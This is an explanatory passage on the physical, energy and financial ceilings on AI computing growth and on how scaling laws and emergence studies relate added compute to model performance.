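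Imec's roadmap shows larger gains elsewhere. The interposer, a slice of silicon that connects a processor to its memory, would hold 300 megabits per square millimetre at A2, up from 40 at N2, a gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude. Each square millimetre of it could supply data 200 times as fast at A2 as at A14. AI chips often wait for data, so this could make real programs faster without raising peak speed. Manufacturers can also stack layers of logic to fit more transistors above the same area, but each layer costs money to process, and heat escapes less easily from a stack.

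### The cost of a transistor and of a factory

Cost per transistor has been roughly flat since the 28 nm node of the early 2010s, and it may now be rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that making a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 at TSMC's N5 node and will cost about $11 at A16, a successor to N2. The estimate comes from a private model with uncertain inputs, and Bajarin is more confident in the upward trend than in the exact figures.

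The imec roadmap gives little reason to expect a return to falling costs. From N2 to A3, density rises by an average of 27 percent per node. If the cost of processing silicon keeps rising by 30 percent or more per generation, the increase will cancel the whole gain in density.

Cheaper transistors therefore probably explain little of the 49 percent yearly gain in computing per dollar on AI chips. Designers have mostly gotten more arithmetic out of each transistor, and this has a limit too. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that Nvidia's H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. A bare 16-bit multiplier needs roughly 4,800. A chip made only of multipliers would gain 1.5 orders of magnitude, but it would have no memory or way to control the calculation. The realistic gain is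 perhaps one order of magnitude or less.

Chip factories are also getting more expensive. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that their cost doubles every four years. Recent growth has been a little slower. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16. Those generations are about five years apart, which implies a doubling time of nearly six years. Part of the increase comes from new transistor structures and wiring that make much of the old equipment useless.

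At Rock's rate, the cost of a $29 billion factory would grow to 1 percent of present world output in a little over twenty years. An expensive factory can still pay for itself if it makes enough valuable chips, and AI companies are currently willing to pay for them. Bajarin thinks progress at the leading edge would have slowed drastically without these companies. If AI spending fell, companies would probably buy fewer chips and manufacturers would have less money to develop better ones.

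### Energy per operation

For about half a century, the number of computations per joule doubled every 1.57 years, or grew tenfold every 5.2 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.6 years, and the tenfold time to 8.6 years, partly because Dennard scaling ended around 2005. The energy efficiency of AI hardware is growing somewhat faster, by roughly 40 percent a year according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, or tenfold in 6.8 years.

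Physics sets a minimum for any computer that erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what it held. The cell had two possible states and now has one. A system with W equally likely states has entropy k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At temperature T, this requires heat of at least

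Q = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, Q is 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Rolf Landauer of IBM published the principle in 1961.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation, 8.4 orders of magnitude more than Landauer's limit of kT ln 2 for one bit. That gap overstates the room for improvement, because an operation involves many bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that an efficient chip would have to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. A multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation would take about 16 times as many. If each switch used exactly kT ln 2, energy efficiency could still improve by 3.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude.

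Present chips can't get that close. Their technology, known as CMOS, needs more than the minimum energy per switch, because otherwise random thermal motion would keep flipping bits. It also has to charge the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues wrote the energy of one operation as

E = Q_S × N + C × L × N × V²,

where Q_S is the heat from one switch, N is the number of switches and also of wires charged, C is a wire's capacitance per metre, L is its average length and V is the supply voltage. They gave each quantity a range, such as 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules for Q_S and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V. At the middle of the ranges on a logarithmic scale, switches and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules.

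Drawing values at random from the ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16 bits, this is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100, or 2.3 orders of magnitude higher. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a limit anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would be unsurprising. The conversion assumes that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, but the H100 does only twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. If that pattern held down to 4 bits, the limit would be 2.9 orders of magnitude above the H100's efficiency.

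Chipmakers have used up some of this room since the H100 came out in 2022. According to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, each H100 needed about 1,700 watts, including networking and cooling. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s and runs on about 946 megawatts, or 630 watts per H100 equivalent. Even allowing for cooling, which the newer figure leaves out, efficiency has about doubled. That leaves a little under two orders of magnitude, which would last until about 2040 if efficiency grows 40 percent a year.

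The limit that Ho and colleagues calculated doesn't cover analogue chips, chips that compute inside their memory or, most importantly, reversible computing. A reversible operation, such as NOT, loses no information, because its input can be worked out from its output, so Landauer's minimum doesn't apply to it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation with reversible operations alone. In principle, such a computer's circuits could recover the energy they use instead of turning it into heat. Engineers have built small circuits that recover part of it, but nobody has a practical replacement for an AI chip.

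Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. If chips became free, the cost of the same work would fall from $33,000 to $3,000, or by 1.0 order of magnitude. If they also became 207 times as energy-efficient, the total reduction would be 3.4 orders of magnitude. At the present rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, computing per dollar would reach that limit in about twenty years. After that, it could improve only if electricity became cheaper or chips no longer used CMOS.

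### The ultimate limit

The limits set by the basic laws of physics are much higher. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Lloyd calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if nothing else limited it. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can do at most 2E/πħ operations per second. One kilogram has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

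Reaching that speed would require turning all the computer's mass into energy. Its memory would look like a plasma at about a billion degrees, and correcting its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's power output. Lloyd estimated that ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds three to nine orders of magnitude below Lloyd's main figure.

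These limits don't affect forecasts for this century. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, and doubling that every two years until 2100 would add only 11 orders of magnitude. Lloyd calculated that Moore's law would take 250 years to cover the 40 orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate limit, and he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

### Electricity

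Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In November 2026 the largest was the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, which could draw 1,037 megawatts. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, 3.5 orders of magnitude more than a one-gigawatt site uses. If that growth continued, a single site would need all the world's electricity in just under ten years.

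Known plans are behind that pace. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, while the trend implies about 3,700 by then. Companies may still announce something bigger, since a gigawatt site takes only about two years to build.

AI as a whole has less room to grow, because it already uses many sites. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is only about two orders of magnitude below the world's entire electricity output. Epoch AI estimates that training took only about a third of AI's power in 2025, so developers could still shift some power to training from experiments and from running models for users.

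The world can also generate more electricity. The Earth receives nearly five orders of magnitude more power from the Sun than all its power stations produce, so the limit is how fast people can build solar farms, power stations and grids. The most recent American power stations above three gigawatts took around five years to build.

### The forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 2.6 orders of magnitude above the largest known run, Grok 4, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows Epoch's range for each constraint in orders of magnitude above Grok 4.

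| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | OOM above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 2.3 to 4.0 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 2.1 to 5.6 |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 3.8 to 5.3 |

The last row is there because a model has to process its data in many steps, one after another, and each step takes some minimum time no matter how many chips share the work.

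Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, shorter number formats to double the work per joule, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

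Later estimates are similar. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would draw more than 4 gigawatts, according to Modern Power Systems. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputer would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts by 2030 if trends continued. The $200 billion now looks low, because Epoch AI has since estimated that data centres cost about $44 billion per gigawatt, which would put a 9-gigawatt supercomputer at nearly $400 billion.

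Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, is more optimistic about computing. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest models at the time of the report, and finds no single compelling reason for the trend to stop before 2030. It lists the most likely causes of a break in the trend as a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research, though the last of these could also speed up growth.

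So far, construction is roughly on schedule. The 2024 analysis expected sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the first site has already passed 1 gigawatt. Chip production has been more constrained. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, rather than transistors.

Training runs are lagging behind the hardware. If Colossus 2 worked on one model for 8.6 months at 40 percent of peak speed, it could do about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly thirty times as much as Grok 4 took. No developer is known to have done a training run close to that size. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 from Grok 4's level, the largest run would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year from now on. The hardware for that may well exist, but companies would have to use it for training rather than for serving customers.

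### Money

World output is about $120 trillion a year, 5.4 orders of magnitude more than the cost of OpenAI's final training runs of 2024, which was about $500 million. The cost of leading runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate it would reach 1 percent of world output around 2030 and all of it around 2034.

Total spending is much closer to its limit. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is 2.1 orders of magnitude below world output. Investment of every kind, from houses to railways, makes up about a quarter of output, so AI spending could grow by only 1.5 orders of magnitude before it replaced all other investment. Epoch AI found that US investment in computing infrastructure had doubled its share of the economy to 1.4 percent by the first quarter of 2026.

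Whether finance is already holding AI back is disputed. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, citing a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of about $7 trillion. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was also on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend increasingly on savings, lenders and investors.

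Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. That could be true even if investors become wary of the industry as a whole, since they may keep backing one or two leaders. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But even a leader can't sustain such growth for long. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass 1 percent of world output in about two and a half years.

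The ceiling would rise if AI made the economy much larger. *AI in 2030* argues that AI would be worth trillions of dollars if it significantly raised productivity, and that this would justify much more investment. That may be true, but it makes the argument partly circular. The growth in computing was supposed to help show that AI will become very valuable, but here the growth continues only if more computing produces very valuable AI.

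### How much room is left

| Ceiling | Measured from | Room (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic density on imec's roadmap to 2038 | N2 | 0.5 |
| Cost per transistor | newest nodes | none at present |
| Arithmetic per transistor | H100 | about 1, at most 1.5 |
| Energy per operation, CMOS | H100 | 2.3 ± 0.7, with nearly 2 left |
| Energy per operation, Landauer's limit | H100 | 3.7 to 5.7 |
| World electricity output | a one-gigawatt site | 3.5 |
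| World electricity output | all AI computing | about 2 |
| World economic output | OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | 5.4 |
| World economic output | yearly capital spending on AI | 2.1 |
| Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter | H100 | more than 20 |

Unlike most of these rows, power and efficiency can be added together, because the computing done in a given time is watts multiplied by operations per joule. Suppose a single run used a tenth of the world's electricity, or 350 gigawatts, which is about 2.6 orders of magnitude more than Colossus 2. If efficiency also improved by the remaining 1.9 or so orders of magnitude, the run could do about 4 × 10^32 FLOP in 8.6 months, 5.9 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4.

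This estimate is generous, because money would probably run short before electricity. At $44 billion per gigawatt, the data centres would cost about $15 trillion, or an eighth of a year's world output.

A common reply to such estimates is that many earlier predictions of the end of Moore's law were wrong. In the early 2000s, for example, the industry's roadmap forecast that leakage would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. Then manufacturers introduced the FinFET, a transistor whose gate wraps around three sides of the channel, and cut leakage by orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 measurement that put leakage at less than 2 percent of a processor's energy use.

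This is a good reason to doubt that density will stop at imec's last node, or that efficiency will stop at the CMOS limit, because both figures assume roughly the present kind of chip. But the record is more mixed than the reply implies. By around 2005, voltages had nearly stopped falling and clock rates had stopped rising quickly, and neither trend has resumed. Optimists have also been wrong. Lloyd noted in 2000 that two more decades of the trend would lead to computers that process information on single atoms, but each transistor on an H100 takes up the area of about 70,000 silicon atoms in a single layer. A trend can end only once, so most predictions of its end will be wrong even if it does end.

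The reply does not apply to the ceilings on electricity and spending, or to Landauer's limit for circuits that erase information. A better transistor would give more computing per watt and per dollar, but it would not let companies keep multiplying their budgets by 3.5 every year. Those budgets have paid for over three quarters of the recent growth in training compute.

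## What each tenfold increase in computing has bought

In several fields, each tenfold increase in computing has brought a roughly constant improvement, such as about 240 rating points in computer chess. Researchers can forecast some of a language model's test scores one to three orders of magnitude of computing ahead, but mostly on tasks that smaller models have already begun to do. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will first do something that smaller models can't do at all.

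### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of computing power and performance in five fields. For each field they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

performance = a + b × log₁₀ C,

where C is computing power and b is the gain from a tenfold increase.

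| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein structure | match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

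Steady gains in chess need exponential growth in computing because a program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences multiplies with every move. If each player always has ten options, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking five ahead means checking 100,000. A tenfold increase in speed therefore lets the program look one move further ahead. Weather models have a similar problem, because halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing.

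The returns can look more or less modest depending on the scale of measurement, too. Elo is logarithmic, with a 400-point advantage corresponding to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 242 points multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about four, and should score about 80 percent against its former self. The same result can therefore be described as a constant gain in points or a fourfold improvement in the odds for every tenfold increase in computing.

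The US weather agency NOAA increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its three-day temperature forecasts were off by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017. Computing power grew by about eight orders of magnitude over those 45 years, so a reduction of 0.33°F per tenfold increase accounts for almost all of the improvement. That rate can't continue indefinitely, because another nine tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

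The last two rows of the table are much weaker evidence. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein structure and found usable figures for computing power in only five cases. One of the five was AlphaFold 1, and they estimated its computing power as four times that of another program.

The researchers had planned to study four oil companies but ended up with only BP, because two had too little data and they didn't trust the data from the third. The 43-point gain also comes after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year, which they attribute to the easier sites running out. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold, or 5.3 orders of magnitude, between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimates imply that computing raised the success rate by about 230 percentage points in those 21 years while harder sites lowered it by about 290. Estimates of two huge effects that nearly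 cancel are usually a sign that the regression can't separate the two trends.

### Scaling laws for language models

Language models provide much cleaner data, because researchers can train many models of different sizes with the same recipe. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

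A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to compute, model size or the amount of data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When they increased model size and data together, the loss followed

L = (C₀/C)^0.050,

where C is training compute and C₀ is a constant. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. A tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of 11 percent. Four orders of magnitude cut it by 37 percent, and halving it takes six.

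This formula allows the loss to fall all the way to zero, which can't happen, because nobody could predict every next word of real text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. If a developer always splits the compute between N and D in the best way, the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β).

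The published fit gives a γ of about 0.154, but the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found this error in *Chinchilla Scaling* after recovering 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart. Uncertainty as small as the published fit reported would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the original researchers had done fewer than 500. The corrected fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and gives a γ of about 0.178.

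| Fit | What shrinks | Exponent | Cut from a tenfold increase | Cut from four OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total loss | 0.050 | 11% | 37% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | reducible loss | 0.154 | 30% | 76% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | reducible loss | 0.178 | 34% | 81% |

The exponent of 0.05 comes from fits that leave out the floor. Applying it to the reducible loss is an easy mistake, and it makes returns to computing look much worse than they are. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares exponents across the literature and finds that nearly all are about 0.05 when the fit leaves out the floor, including one from a refit of the data that had given 0.154.

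The choice of formula matters most for long extrapolations. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which 92 percent is the floor. Four more orders of magnitude of compute would reduce that loss by only about 6 percent under this formula, compared with 37 percent under the simple power law.

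Existing data don't determine the floor very well. In one set of experiments in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the fitted exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074 when the upper limit on the floor was changed. The best fit used two power-law terms, a steep one for small models and a much flatter one, with an exponent of about 0.03, for larger models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes.

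Forecasts of a model's loss can be very accurate when they extrapolate over only a few orders of magnitude of compute. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### From prediction error to what a model can do

A lower loss means better predictions on average, but users care about particular tasks, and most of the tokens in the average have nothing to do with any one task. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic well enough to reduce its loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005, which would hardly show on a chart.

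Small differences in loss can also go with large differences in test scores. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but less than a quarter of the training data, and the two took about the same amount of compute. The corrected formula gives losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the typical probability of the right token rose from about 13.5 to 13.9 percent. Yet Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

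Some researchers therefore try to predict test scores directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, after an adjustment for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They fitted A and α separately for each of 12 tests, using models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. The worst was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

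These are good forecasts, but a factor of 6.7 is only 0.8 orders of magnitude. The largest models had about four orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4. The team also kept the mix of training data and the ratio of tokens to parameters the same. They fitted the formula only to models that scored at least 5 points better than chance, so their method needs models that can already do a little of the task.

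Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested longer extrapolations in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They had the Pythia models, a public family whose training compute spans about five orders of magnitude, write out solutions to mathematics problems. Forecasts of the largest model's success rate on GSM8K became reliable only when the fit included models whose training compute was within about two orders of magnitude of its own. The error in −ln Q, where Q is the success rate, was then about 10 percent for one attempt per problem. If the true success rate were 5 percent, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7 or 6.7 percent.

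A different formula relates the success rate to the probability a model assigns to a correct reference solution. It stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude, but to use it for a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict that probability.

| Study | Distance of the forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | up to 0.8 OOM | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
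| Schaeffer and colleagues | up to about 2 OOM | about 10% of −ln Q, for one attempt |

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models that used a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse as models grew, even when the average improved smoothly.

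Other recent methods use information beyond total compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates measurements from early in a training run to about 18 times more compute, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the text supplied with each question, and reports that its formula holds across three orders of magnitude of training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that takes the losses on individual tokens as input. The network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44 percent better than a standard S-shaped curve did, which suggests that averaging the loss discards useful information.

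Successful forecasts may also be unrepresentative, since researchers tend to choose tests on which small models show some progress. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern or showed no trend.

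Some of these patterns came from how researchers set up the tests. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in another study that used a different number of answer choices. One trend that looked flat turned upward when the models covered a wider range of losses. Better tests might therefore raise the 39 percent success rate, which isn't a fixed property of language models. But a forecaster still needs to check whether a particular task is predictable.

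### Whether a large change of scale brings new kinds of result

People who expect dramatic results from much more computing often argue that a big enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind. The mathematician Richard Hamming (1997) gave a well-known version of this argument in *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering*, where he wrote that a factor of ten in any technology "produces fundamentally new effects". *Book Review* (2023) recounts that he had in mind people who dismissed early computers as just a faster way to do routine calculations.

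Hamming's rule is a useful warning against assuming that a faster machine will only do more of the same work. It is of little use for forecasting, because it gives no way to tell which new effects will appear or what would count as one. Price-performance has grown by more than ten orders of magnitude since the 1940s, and it would be easy to find a new effect for each of them in hindsight.

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson made the more careful argument that although everything obeys the same fundamental laws, knowing those laws isn't enough to work out how large systems behave. His main example was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple parts doesn't share the symmetry of the laws that govern it. For example, the laws of physics treat every point in space alike, but the atoms in a crystal settle at particular points.

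Anderson's argument supports the idea that large systems can do things their parts can't. But it is a poor basis for forecasting what those things will be, because he argued that even someone who knows the underlying laws may be unable to derive them from those laws. He was also writing about the number of interacting parts in a physical system, and more arithmetic may not have the same effect.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) applied a general definition of emergence from Anderson's essay to AI, calling an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP to improve on the same problems, roughly five times as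 much.

Results on a test called Word in Context show how a forecaster can be too pessimistic. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's later model, PaLM, kept that aspect of the design, yet its largest version, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, did better than chance. The next smaller PaLM had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly an order of magnitude less, so we can't tell from these results how sudden the improvement was.

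Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps are a "mirage" produced by the choice of measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their main claim, that nonlinear or discontinuous measures make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a test gives credit only if all ten tokens of an answer are right, and a model gets each token right independently with probability p. The model then passes with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1 percent to 3 percent to 35 percent.

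If this explained every case, forecasters could measure p in small models and predict the jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in models whose scores were still close to chance, but they pointed out that this didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise.

Later work found sudden changes that remain under a smoother measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured models' accuracy on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, along with the probability they gave to the correct choice. Both began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported sudden changes but not all.

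Loss is fairly predictable, but researchers find the loss threshold for a task by looking at models that have already crossed it. For a task that no model can do, they don't know where the threshold is, or whether there is one, so they can't use it to forecast when a model will be able to do the task.

Another difficulty is that chance can affect whether a model learns a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained models of the same size, changing only the random numbers used in training. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding and the others failing. The groups remained when the researchers replaced the pass-or-fail score with a continuous one. Larger models were more likely to succeed.

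*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a likely cause of sudden jumps in performance in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starting points. Performance on a task jumped when a model learned which earlier words to pay attention to. These models are tiny by current standards, and chance may matter less in large ones. But a company usually trains its largest model only once, so even if it knew the exact probability that a model of that size would learn a task, it couldn't be sure that its own model would.

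Forecasters can sometimes predict how an ability will grow once it has begun to appear, at least on a smooth measure. Evidence about past emergence also makes it reasonable to expect that larger models will do some things that current ones can't. But neither kind of prediction is enough to name a particular new ability and calculate how much compute it will take.

### Computing power did not grow alone

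Even where performance has risen steadily with computing, the historical slope may not measure the effect of computing. Faster machines, better methods and more data all arrived over the same decades. Suppose that performance depends on both computing and methods, that computing grows by g orders of magnitude a year and contributes b points for each one, and that better methods add m points a year. Performance then rises by bg + m a year. Dividing by g gives

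slope in the historical record = b + m/g,

so a regression on computing power alone credits computing with the gains from methods.

The computing power used in chess grew by about 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. If better algorithms added 10 Elo points a year, they would account for 71 of the 242 points gained per tenfold increase in computing, leaving 171 for computing. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed, which suggests that most of the 242 came from computing. But Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, whereas Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer that checked 200 million positions per second.

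In Go, a better algorithm gave developers a reason to use more computing. Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move partly by playing out many random continuations, greatly improved Go programs starting in 2006. It also runs well on many processors, and in 2008 the developers of one program moved it to supercomputers. A chart of strength against computing power can't show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm and how much from the added computing.

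Thompson and colleagues argue that the relationship is causal because weather agencies and other users test whether extra computing improves their results before they pay for it, and have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that basis. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show that the estimated size of the effect is right. The team acknowledges that its figure for computing implicitly includes the effect of the changes in algorithms needed to use it. The high percentages of variation explained don't confirm the estimate either, because any two quantities that rise steadily over time will be closely correlated.

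The same problem affects the record for language models. In the survey of emergent abilities, GPT-3 needed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP before it could add four- and five-digit numbers from a few examples. Another team trained models to write down the intermediate steps of a sum, and this began to help with eight-digit addition at 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP. The tests weren't identical, but the change in training method lowered the apparent threshold by about 3.5 orders of magnitude, equal to about five years of growth in training compute at the rate since 2020.

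The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. They learn to work through a problem at length before answering, so they also use more computing for each answer. Since then, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has risen 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. No one could have predicted from the growth of training compute that progress would more than double in speed.

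*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later stages of training can change test scores substantially without adding pre-training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers sometimes accept a higher loss to get a small model that is cheap to run. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ for reasons that a chart of compute doesn't show.

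Controlled experiments avoid much of this confounding by keeping the recipe fixed, so the scaling laws and the forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues are better evidence about computing itself than the history of chess or weather prediction. But most controlled forecasts of task performance reach only one or two orders of magnitude ahead, while the history covers many.

Even in a controlled experiment, "more compute" usually means more data as well. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if model size grows while the data stay fixed, or the other way round. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, using four more orders of magnitude of compute than Chinchilla did would cut the reducible loss by 81 percent if the developer increased both model size and data a hundredfold, which would take 140 trillion tokens. If the data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens and all the extra compute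 went into a larger model, the cut would be only about 50 percent, and no further increase in model size could raise that much.

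## Using the brain and evolution to mark a point on the scale

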